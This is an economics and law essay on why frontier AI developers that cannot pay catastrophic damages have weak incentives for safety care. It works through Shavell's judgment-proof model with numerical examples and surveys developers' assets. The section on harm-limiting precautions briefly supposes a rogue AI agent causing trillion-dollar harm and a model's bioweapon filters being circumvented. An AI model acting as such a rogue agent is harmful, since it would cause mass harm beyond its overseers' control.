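# Judgment-proof AI developers and the limits of tort liability for catastrophic risk

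## How tort liability is meant to make firms careful

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court has ordered or would order. Individuals and firms often cause harm well beyond their assets, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell noted in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). The problem is extreme for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If such a model helped a terrorist group build a biological weapon, paying for all the harm could bankrupt any company in the industry. The law professors Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agree on this, though they disagree about much else in AI liability.

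Ramakrishnan calls the American rules that apply to AI development before any harm occurs "anemic", which leaves courts to do most of the regulating after harm has occurred. How well they can do this depends partly on how much money they can collect.

### What the injured person has to prove

A tort is an act or omission that injures a person or damages property and for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. The injured person, or the estate of someone who has died, is the plaintiff and sues the defendant. Most US tort law is state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). An employer is generally liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, so a plaintiff can sue the company instead of an individual engineer.

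AI developers already face such suits. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing the company of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers. These suits concern injuries to individuals, which tort law routinely handles.

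Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs irrigation pumps on farms. The agent misreads a water gauge and leaves a pump running, and the water ruins a neighbour's barn, which costs $50,000 to repair. The neighbour has no contract with the developer but can still sue it.

To win a negligence case, the neighbour must prove four things. The first is duty, meaning that the developer had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like the neighbour. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security. The second is breach, a failure to take that care. For example, the developer may have skipped a test with faulty gauge readings that a reasonably careful developer would have run. The neighbour must also show an injury of a kind that courts recognise. A ruined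 barn easily qualifies, but courts are more reluctant to award damages for lost revenue alone.

The last element, causation, requires that the flood would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the developer responsible. This usually means that the developer could have anticipated this sort of injury.

Causation may be hard to prove against an AI developer. The neighbour has to show that the agent caused the flood, and also that the skipped test would have exposed the fault and led the developer to fix it or hold the agent back. Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models may make this hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts tend to relax the burden of proof when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of plaintiffs with plausible claims, and gives asbestos litigation as the most important case. Ramakrishnan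 is persuasive that courts can relax the burden, but a developer planning a release today cannot be sure that they will.

Negligence is liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the neighbour $50,000 even if it had run every test anyone could think of. American courts use strict liability sparingly. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the standard examples: someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. According to Shavell (2018), before imposing this kind of strict liability, a court must find that the activity is uncommon and that it is highly dangerous even when conducted with reasonable care.

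Sellers of defective products face a separate form of strict liability, under which the plaintiff must prove the defect but not carelessness. Whether this rule covers AI models is unsettled, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Negligence is therefore the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now, as Weil and Ramakrishnan both say. Weil wants courts or legislatures to add strict liability, while Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the foundation and make it easier for plaintiffs to use.

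If the neighbour wins, the court awards compensatory damages to cover the victim's losses, which here are $50,000. If the flood had injured someone, the award could also cover pain and suffering. In exceptional cases the court adds punitive damages to punish or deter. If the developer's own engineers had reported the gauge fault and its managers had shipped the agent anyway, a jury might add another $150,000. Constitutional and statutory limits can reduce such awards.

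### How damages turn harm into a cost

Economists call the flooded barn a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither chose it nor profit from it. Without liability, the developer would pay for wages and computing but not for the damage to the barn. Weil sees the central policy problem of frontier AI as a negative externality too, because developers create risks, including catastrophic ones, that other people bear. When the developer has to pay for the harm, it bears the cost itself, which economists call internalising the cost.

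Suppose the developer has 1,000 pump agents in use, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a $50,000 flood in a given year. They would cause about 20 floods and $1 million of damage a year. A better gauge test would cost $300,000 a year and prevent half the floods, saving the neighbours $500,000. If the developer owes nothing for floods, it saves $300,000 by skipping the test. If it pays for every flood, running the test saves it a net $200,000, so it does so without anyone ordering it to.

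The developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop adding safeguards. Suppose a further safeguard would cost $400,000 and prevent only two more floods, which would do $100,000 of damage. The developer won't buy it, and that is the right choice for society as a whole. This is why economists usually want damages under strict liability to equal the harm. Firms spend too little on safety when damages are lower than the harm, and buy precautions that cost more than they save when damages are higher.

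The standard reason to set damages above the harm is that some injurers escape liability because nobody traces the damage to them. If neighbours could trace only one flood in four to the agent, the developer would pay for only a quarter of the damage it caused. Shavell would correct this by dividing the harm by the probability of liability. If each flood did $50,000 of harm, damages of $200,000 for each traced flood would restore the right incentive. The extra $150,000 would be punitive damages, set by a formula without judging the developer's wickedness.

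Negligence can produce the same level of care. If the court treats the $300,000 test as reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes nothing for the remaining floods, and one that skips it risks owing for all of them, so running the test is cheaper. But the court must also decide which precautions were worth their cost and whether the developer took them, whereas under strict liability it has to establish only the harm and its cause. Courts make mistakes on both questions, and a firm that fears a mistake may spend too much on care.

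This account treats tort law as a way to prevent harm, although it also compensates victims. Shavell argues that compensation alone could not justify the system. Estimates suggest that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more on the process, and ordinary insurance would compensate victims far more cheaply. On this view, the justification for the expense must rest in large part on the incentive to reduce risk.

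### Care, activity level and survival

The gauge test is an example of care, meaning what a firm spends or gives up to lower the risk of an activity it carries on. The developer also decides how many pump agents to sell, if any, which economists call its activity level. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) worked out the distinction using drivers, who can drive more carefully and can also drive less.

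Strict liability and negligence have different effects on activity level, which here is the number of pump agents in use. After the gauge test, 1,000 agents still cause about $500,000 of flooding a year, or $500 per agent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that damage and has to recover the money through the price. A farmer who values the agent at only $200 more than it costs to make and test will not buy it. This is the right outcome, because the sale would do more damage than good. Shavell wrote in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) that prices then tend to reflect the full social cost of production. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for the remaining floods. Its price leaves out the $500, so the farmer buys the agent and too many agents are in use.

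Scholars disagree about how far this weakness of negligence applies to frontier AI. Weil compares a developer to a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, examining their tests and safeguards but not the decision to release a poorly understood model.

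Ramakrishnan thinks this underrates negligence. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be a failure of reasonable care, and courts have accepted similar claims. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. AI developers defended themselves by saying that they had taken reasonable precautions, and Ramakrishnan found none that claimed its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

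The drug case supports Ramakrishnan's argument when a model is too dangerous to release at all. It helps less when a model is worth releasing but the developer deploys it too widely or too soon, because the question is then how widely or how soon to release it. Research raises a similar difficulty. Shavell lists research and development among the activities that courts struggle to include in a standard of care, and Weil argues that negligence gives a developer reason to adopt established safety methods but little reason to invent better ones.

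In these examples the developer reduces risk because it expects to pay damages. Liability can also reduce risk when nobody at a firm foresees them, by changing which kinds of firm an industry contains. This is called selection. Suppose two companies sell pump agents under strict liability. One runs the gauge test and spends $800,000 a year on testing and damages together. The other skips the test out of habit or overconfidence and spends $1 million. The first can charge less and win customers, while the second loses money until it shrinks or closes. Risk falls even if no manager changes a decision, because the careful firm now makes up more of the industry.

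### Limited liability and bankruptcy

Both effects depend on the firm actually paying, and the law limits what it must pay to the corporation's own assets. Under this rule, called limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested, but the company's creditors ordinarily cannot pursue the shareholders' houses or savings. Limited liability has covered tort claims in the United States for more than a century, as Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991).

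The usual defence of limited liability is that companies could not raise capital efficiently without it. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that this holds for torts. A bank that lends to a company can examine its finances and charge more for a risky loan, but the owner of a barn downstream never agreed to lend the developer anything. They also pointed to two problems with limited liability that match the two choices above. Shareholders have a reason to let the company spend too little on precautions, and investors put too much money into hazardous industries, since a business can be worth owning even when it does more harm than good.

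A company that cannot pay its debts usually goes into bankruptcy. The filing creates an "estate" that contains virtually everything the company owns (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Under Chapter 11, the company can then work out a reorganisation plan with its creditors, so a bankrupt developer may survive. Secured creditors, who lent against particular assets such as buildings or computer chips, are paid first. People with tort claims and general creditors, such as unpaid suppliers, then share what is left in proportion to the size of their claims. Shareholders are paid last.

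Suppose the pump company sells an agent to a water authority, and the agent opens a reservoir gate and floods a town, doing $380 million of damage. The company has $100 million in assets. It owes $60 million to a bank, whose loan is secured on those assets, and $20 million to suppliers. After the bank is repaid, $40 million remains to meet the $400 million owed to the townspeople and suppliers, or ten cents on the dollar. The townspeople receive $38 million and bear the other $342 million of the damage. The shareholders lose their investment but owe nothing more.

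If the flood had done ten times as much damage, the townspeople would have received about a cent on the dollar, and the company and its shareholders would have lost no more than they did. Weil observes that beyond the point of bankruptcy, a company has no further financial reason to care how much larger the harm might be. This raises the question of how much liability still encourages care, restrains activity and puts pressure on careless firms when the possible harm exceeds everything the firm owns.

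## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

A firm that might cause more harm than it can pay for has reason to treat the harm as no larger than its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, so they have no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

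Most later work starts from Shavell's model. J. S. Summers had analysed part of the problem three years earlier in a law review comment, *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), including how a negligence rule reduces it. Summers assumed that nobody could buy liability insurance. Shavell added insurance and separated the decision to take care from the decision to engage in the activity.

### Shavell's model

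The model has one firm and one possible accident, which would do a fixed amount of harm, h. The victims cannot protect themselves. The firm has assets y and chooses a level of care x, measured in money. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the dollar before.

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its size:

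x + p(x)h

This sum is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

Under strict liability, a firm whose assets cover the harm faces the same sum, because it pays for its care and also pays h if an accident happens. A firm with smaller assets can pay only what it has. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. This firm stops adding care when one more dollar would reduce its own expected payment by a dollar. It reaches that point too early, because its payment is smaller than the harm. Shavell proved that such a firm takes no care at all if its assets are low enough, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

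The second formula assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average outcome. Shavell's results on care also cover risk-averse injurers, who would accept a lower average outcome for more certainty.

In this simple model, a firm with assets worth a tenth of the harm behaves exactly like a rich firm that victims trace only one time in ten. Summers and Shavell both treated the two cases as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue for treating them separately, because the two firms behave differently in more realistic models. The remedies also differ, because raising damages corrects for untraced harm but has no effect on a firm that already cannot pay in full.

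### A trillion-dollar example

The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Suppose a developer plans to release a model that could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. With no care, the chance of this is 2 percent. Care reduces it according to

p(x) = 0.02e^(-x)

where x is in billions of dollars. Under this formula, every $693 million of care halves the risk. The developer has $100 billion in assets.

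The socially optimal spending on care minimises x + 20e^(-x), where x is that spending and 20e^(-x) is the expected harm, both in billions of dollars. With no care, a 2 percent chance of $1 trillion in harm gives an expected harm of $20 billion. The total is lowest when the developer spends about $3.0 billion on care, which reduces the risk to 0.1 percent and the expected harm to $1 billion. Care and expected harm together then cost about $4.0 billion.

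The developer can lose only its own $100 billion, so a 2 percent risk gives it an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore chooses its spending on care, x billion dollars, to minimise x + 2e^(-x). It spends about $0.69 billion, which leaves the risk at 1 percent, ten times the best level. At that risk, its own expected loss is $1 billion, while the expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion.

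At that point, spending another $100 million on care would reduce expected harm by about $950 million. It would reduce the developer's expected payment by only about $95 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs won't spend the money.

The table gives the same calculation for firms of other sizes. The two negligence columns assume that courts require the socially best level of care, $3.0 billion, and correctly judge whether the firm took it.

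| Assets | Care under strict liability | Risk | Care under negligence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion or less | none | 2% | none | 2% |
| $100 billion | $0.69 billion | 1% | $0.69 billion | 1% |
| $200 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.5% | $1.39 billion | 0.5% |
| $400 billion | $2.08 billion | 0.25% | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion or more | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $3.0 billion | 0.1% |

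A firm with less than $50 billion in assets takes no care, because even the first dollar it spent on care would reduce its expected payment by less than a dollar. Under strict liability, a firm takes the best level of care only when its assets equal the whole harm.

If the catastrophe would instead cost $10 trillion, the best level of care rises to about $5.3 billion, which would reduce the risk to 0.01 percent. The developer with $100 billion still spends $0.69 billion and leaves the risk at 1 percent, because h does not appear in the sum it minimises. The expected harm rises to $100 billion. Liability would give this developer no reason to prefer a model that could do $1 trillion of harm to an equally profitable one that could do $10 trillion with the same chance of disaster.

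The model includes only the assets a court can take. Founders may also fear for their reputations, or for their own lives in a large enough catastrophe, and those motives don't depend on the firm's assets. But they would exist without tort law too, so they don't restore the incentive that liability is supposed to add.

### Too much activity and too little insurance

Being judgment-proof also affects whether a firm engages in a risky activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. Because it can lose only those assets, it might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm.

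In the trillion-dollar example, the developer expects to pay $0.69 billion for care and $1 billion in damages, so it will release any model that brings in more than $1.69 billion. If a model would bring in $2 billion, the developer gains about $0.3 billion on average by releasing it. But the cost of care and the expected harm to other people total $10.69 billion, so society loses about $8.7 billion on average. Even with the best possible care, the total cost would be $4.0 billion, twice what the model would bring in, so nobody should release it.

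A negligence rule allows even firms that can pay to engage in too much risky activity, and Shavell notes that limited assets add to this excess. A firm that finds it cheaper to be careless and risk bankruptcy than to take the required care will also release models that would be unprofitable with that care.

In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm with assets below the harm it could cause buys no liability insurance, even when insurers sell as much cover as anyone wants at a fair price (a premium equal to the average claim). The person with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, and the developer would spend nine-tenths. If the developer were fully insured and its premium depended on its care, it would spend $3.0 billion on care and $1 billion on the premium, about $4 billion in total, compared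 with the $1.69 billion it expects to pay uninsured.

A risk-averse firm might accept some of that extra cost for certainty. Shavell finds that such a firm buys full cover if its assets exceed a critical level, which is lower than the harm, and otherwise buys none. If the insurer cannot observe the firm's care, the critical level is higher, and a firm above it buys only partial cover. This reluctance to insure is one reason a legislature might make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) examines that option and minimum asset rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

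### Why negligence gives sharper incentives

The table shows that negligence does better than strict liability for the firm with $400 billion. The firm gains much more from taking the best level of care under negligence, because reaching that required level removes its liability altogether, while under strict liability the same care only reduces the chance that it will have to pay.

Under negligence, a firm with $400 billion that takes the required care spends $3.0 billion and owes nothing after an accident. If it takes less, its cheapest option is to spend $2.08 billion on care and accept a 0.25 percent chance of losing everything. That chance is an expected loss of $1 billion, which brings the total to $3.08 billion, slightly more than the required care costs. The two options cost the same for a firm with about $368 billion, so firms with more than that take full care. Under strict liability,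 a firm needs $1 trillion before it takes full care.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, explain negligence's advantage over strict liability by two subsidies that victims pay. When a careless firm goes bankrupt, its victims bear the harm it cannot cover, which rewards carelessness. Under negligence, victims also bear the harm that a careful firm causes, which rewards care. Strict liability has only the first subsidy, so nothing offsets the reward for carelessness.

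The second subsidy is too small to make the developer with $100 billion comply. Taking the required care would cost it $3.0 billion, while negligence would cost it $1.69 billion. It therefore chooses negligence and takes exactly the care it would take under strict liability. If the possible harm were $10 trillion and courts raised the required care to match, a firm would need about $3.7 trillion in assets for compliance to cost less than negligence.

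A less demanding standard would make this developer safer. When courts require the ideal $3.0 billion of care, the developer spends only $0.69 billion, and the risk is 1 percent. If they required only $1.6 billion, it would comply, because that is less than the $1.69 billion it would expect not complying to cost, and the risk would fall to 0.4 percent. A court would need to know the firm's assets to set such a standard, and the same standard would be too lenient for a richer firm.

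The $368 billion figure also assumes that a careless firm is liable for every catastrophe, including those that would have happened even if it had been careful. As the flooded barn showed, a plaintiff must normally prove that the harm would not have occurred without the breach. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan added this requirement to the model and found that the negligence rule's advantage disappears in the case Shavell studied.

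If the firm with $400 billion in assets spends $2.08 billion on care, the risk of catastrophe is 0.25 percent. Full care would still have left a 0.1 percent risk, so two in five of the possible catastrophes would have happened anyway, and the firm does not have to pay for those. This lowers its expected damages from $1 billion to $0.6 billion and its total cost, including the spending on care, to $2.68 billion. Full care would cost $3.0 billion, so the firm chooses to be negligent. When damages are reduced this way, a firm takes full care under negligence only if its assets reach $1 trillion, the same threshold as under strict liability.

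A court could not measure these shares after a single catastrophe. It would have to decide whether better testing would have prevented that catastrophe, and the outcome would depend heavily on who has to prove it. Ramakrishnan's view that courts will relax the burden of proof therefore matters for firms' incentives to take care as well as for compensation. If a court presumes causation once the plaintiff has shown carelessness, the lower threshold of $368 billion applies again. If it requires strict proof, negligence has no advantage over strict liability in this example. Firms far below the threshold, such as the developer with $100 billion, are careless either way.

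### When care costs money that victims would otherwise receive

Shavell assumed that care does not reduce the assets available to victims. This fits a driver who pays closer attention to the road, but it works less well for a company that buys safety equipment, since the money it spends is no longer available to compensate victims. Shavell described the assumption as largely a convenience. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped it and found that a firm facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little.

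Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simpler version of Beard's argument. A firm that has spent x on care has only y - x left to lose, so it minimises

x + p(x)(y - x)

A dollar spent on care costs the firm a dollar if there is no accident, but nothing if an accident bankrupts it, because the victims would have received that dollar anyway. The victims therefore in effect pay a share p(x) of the cost of care, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. If that share is large enough, it can outweigh the firm's incentive to take too little care because it does not bear the full harm.

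Most of an AI developer's safety measures cost money in this sense. Researchers' salaries and computing time for tests come out of the funds that victims could claim, and delaying a release gives up revenue that would have added to those funds. Managers' willingness to listen to an inconvenient warning is closer to the attentiveness of Shavell's driver.

The size of the effect depends on the chance of an accident, and in the trillion-dollar example it is tiny. At a risk of 1 percent, victims pay one cent of each dollar of care. The developer with $100 billion raises its spending on care from $693 million to $696 million. A firm with $500 billion instead spends about $3 million less than in Shavell's version, because its spending on care reduces what it has to lose by more than the subsidy makes up for. Firms take too much care only when their assets are slightly above $1 trillion, and then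 they overspend by at most about $1 million on a budget of $3 billion.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, point out that excessive care can arise even when an accident is very unlikely. This happens in the example, but the excess is too small to matter. Beard's effect would be substantial only for a developer that thought disaster fairly likely. If it put the risk at one in three, victims would be paying a third of its safety budget.

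*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) appears to reverse Shavell's ranking of the two rules. MacMinn found that when care costs money, firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence, and that this holds for corporations as well as for risk-averse individuals. But MacMinn's version of negligence differs from Shavell's in that injurers pay only for harm that their negligence caused, as *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe 2007) points out. A careless firm then pays damages less often than it would under strict liability. It therefore recovers less of its spending on care through smaller payments to victims, and takes slightly less care.

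Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach the same result as MacMinn for risk-neutral firms that take too little care. In the trillion-dollar example, this effect lowers the care of the developer with $100 billion by about $1 million, so MacMinn's result is a weak argument for strict liability. The causation requirement matters more, because it removes the advantage of negligence for firms with between $368 billion and $1 trillion.

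Friehe's paper concerns risk aversion under strict liability. A risk-averse firm that can barely pay for an accident would find the loss more painful than a much richer firm would. In Friehe's numerical example the harm is 10, and injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more. A judgment-proof firm can therefore be more careful than a solvent one. But this exception arises where assets nearly cover the harm. Below that point, Friehe finds that care falls as assets fall, so the result is not reassuring about a firm with a tenth of what it might owe.

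### Care that limits the damage

In the examples so far, care only makes an accident less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that the results change when care instead reduces the harm an accident causes. Their example is lifeboats, which don't prevent shipwrecks but greatly reduce the number of deaths.

A shipowner who would lose everything in a wreck, with or without lifeboats, gains nothing financially from carrying them, however many passengers they would save. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that when care reduces the size of a harm that could bankrupt a firm, the firm takes either no care or the best level of care. If it would go bankrupt anyway, it has no reason to make the harm somewhat smaller. If care can bring the harm well within its assets, the firm pays for all the remaining harm and so has the right incentive.

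Suppose a firm has assets of 100, and taking less care would double the harm from an accident from 120 to 240 while the chance of an accident stays at 10 percent. The average loss would rise from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment would stay at 10 because it can pay at most 100. If taking less care instead doubled the chance of an accident to 20 percent and the harm stayed at 120, the average loss would rise by the same amount, but the firm's expected payment would rise from 10 to 20. The firm therefore has most of the incentive it should have to prevent this accident, but no incentive to reduce the harm from 240 to 120.

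These cases correspond to different AI safety measures. Tests for dangerous abilities before release, filters that stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon, and protection against theft of the model mainly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If a terrorist group gets past these measures and releases a pathogen, they do not reduce the harm. Shavell's model fits them, so a judgment-proof developer will spend something on them, but too little.

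Some precautions, like lifeboats, reduce the harm a catastrophe does. They include a system for shutting down a rogue agent quickly, limits on how many copies of a model may run at once, and a plan for warning hospitals and governments. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is fixed at 1 percent and an emergency shutdown system costs $300 million. If the system reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, it would prevent $8 billion of expected harm, but the developer with $100 billion would gain nothing because it would lose all $100 billion either way. If the system reduced the harm to $80 billion, the developer could pay in full, but it would save only 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, and still would not buy the system. If the harm fell to $40 billion, the developer would buy the system because its expected saving would be $600 million.

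Some precautions, such as releasing a model to a few users at first or refusing to let it control critical systems, make an accident less likely and also limit how far the damage can spread. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest compare this kind of care to driving more slowly. In their basic model, where care does not reduce the firm's assets, a firm with few assets takes too little care, and its care jumps to the best level once its assets are high enough.

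A developer can also have separate measures for reducing the risk of a catastrophe and the harm it would cause. Suppose that, in the formula where care reduces the risk from 2 percent, the developer can also buy the $300 million shutdown system, which reduces the harm to $80 billion. The best plan for society is to buy the system and spend about $470 million on prevention, for a total cost of $1.77 billion including expected harm. The developer would bear all of that cost. Its own expected cost would be slightly lower, at $1.69 billion, if it skipped the shutdown system, spent $690 million on prevention and accepted bankruptcy if the catastrophe happened. The total cost to society would then be $10.69 billion. Because this developer spends more on prevention than the best plan requires, an outsider who looked only at its testing budget might think it unusually careful.

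This conclusion is less stark in practice because real incidents vary in size. A shutdown system that would limit a catastrophe might also limit ordinary accidents, such as a misbehaving agent damaging a customer's data. The developer can pay for those accidents, so it has good reason to limit them and may buy the system for that purpose. But liability gives it no reason to pay extra for a system that would also work against an agent causing a trillion dollars of harm.

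Because harm varies between incidents, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also propose charging the average harm every time. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 do $1 billion of harm and the other does $1 trillion, so the average is about $11 billion. If courts award the actual harm, the developer with $100 billion pays only about $2 billion per incident on average, but it could afford to pay $11 billion each time. Charging the average restores the firm's incentive to prevent incidents if it can't control their size. If it can, average damages remove its incentive to keep an incident small, because it would owe $11 billion whether or not it stopped the agent in time. For care that limits the harm, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest therefore prefer a negligence rule with damages equal to the actual harm.

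## How much AI developers could pay, and how firms shrink that amount

In the trillion-dollar example, a developer's care depended on how much it could lose. This amount is hard to determine for a real company. It varies greatly depending on whether it is measured by the company's cash, contracts or market value, and the owners can change it by how they borrow, lease equipment and set up subsidiaries.

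### Uninsurable risk

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, calls a risk uninsurable if it could cause so much harm that nobody could in practice enforce a compensation award. The obstacle may be a lack of money or courts.

A start-up with $50 million that causes $500 million of harm is judgment-proof, because it goes bankrupt and leaves most of the award unpaid. An insurer might have sold it a $500 million policy, but a larger harm can exceed any policy on sale. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. The AI developer Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

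Other harms would leave no working court. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and Weil notes that a much smaller catastrophe could disrupt society enough to stop the legal system from functioning. Making more companies liable increases what victims can collect if money is the only obstacle, but Weil points out that it does little good if no one is alive to sue or be sued.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Nobody can closely check the probabilities behind this claim, but an example shows why it would matter. Suppose a developer that can pay at most $200 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm and a 0.01 percent chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million from the smaller accident and $1 billion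 from the larger one, but the developer's expected payments are $100 million and $20 million. Liability therefore gives it five times as much reason to worry about the smaller accident, even though the larger one accounts for ten times as much expected harm.

Some harms would go uncompensated even if the developer had unlimited funds. Weil doubts that anyone could bring a tort claim over AI-generated misinformation in an election. If a developer publishes details of its methods, and rivals then rush out careless products, the people those products injure could not realistically sue the first developer because the causal chain is too long.

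### The size of the harm and the size of the firm

California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), uses $1 billion in damage as one threshold for a catastrophe. The harms that worry Weil are thousands of times larger. A million deaths would mean $1 trillion in damages at $1 million each, and about $13 trillion at the value the US Department of Transportation places on preventing a death. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lives and health lost.

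Anthropic's finances are the easiest to compare with these sums because it published them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, it held more cash at the end of June than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $131 billion.

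The share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders were selling less than 3 percent of the shares listed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic therefore had roughly $200 billion in late November, before subtracting what it had spent since June.

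That is enough to pay a $1 billion award 200 times over. For a developer this rich, being judgment-proof is a problem only for harms far above the threshold in SB 53. It could pay only a fifth of a $1 trillion award. In the earlier example, a firm that can lose $200 billion leaves the risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.5 percent, five times the best level.

Anthropic's current income adds little to what it could pay. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*), but its net losses are a poor guide to what victims could collect. Most of its $80 billion loss in the first half was a non-cash charge,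 recorded because notes that convert into its shares became more valuable as the company did.

Anthropic's contracts matter more. By early November, the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Rijo says the spending will stretch over two decades. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Of the $630 billion in computing deals that Tully examined in the October filing, 70 percent were non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it.

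These bills are due in the future, so they do not reduce the cash Anthropic has today. But *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults on others. A damages award smaller than Anthropic's cash could therefore still bankrupt it if paying the award left too little to pay its suppliers.

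Suppliers would also compete with victims in bankruptcy, because claims for broken contracts generally rank equally with tort claims. Suppose a developer has $200 billion and owes victims $1 trillion. It also owes suppliers $300 billion, after subtracting what they earn by renting its unused capacity to other customers. The victims receive about $154 billion, rather than the $200 billion they would receive without the suppliers' claims. Shareholders get nothing either way, so the suppliers' claims reduce victims' compensation without changing the owners' incentives.

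OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Like Anthropic, it has raised enough to pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars but has promised suppliers far more than it has raised.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have established businesses that earn large profits. Their annual reports for 2025 show net assets (assets minus debts) of a little over $400 billion at Alphabet, about $340 billion at Microsoft and about $220 billion at Meta. A profitable company can also pay over time. BP survived the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost it about $65 billion spread over many years. Even so, a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about ten times the combined net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

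### Market value is not money a court can collect

Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), over seven times its cash. Most of the difference is what investors will pay for expected future profits, and a catastrophe could end those expectations within days as customers left and governments intervened.

The company owns little else that a court could sell. It spent $482 million on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026, which Tully found surprisingly low. Its models are valuable, but a court might not want to sell a model that had just helped to cause a disaster, and might find few buyers if it tried.

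Market value still helps victims, but only if the business survives the accident. A company worth $1.5 trillion that owes $300 billion can sell new shares to pay the debt. Victims can also receive shares in a bankruptcy. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville reorganised in the 1980s, a trust for the people it had harmed ended up with most of its stock.

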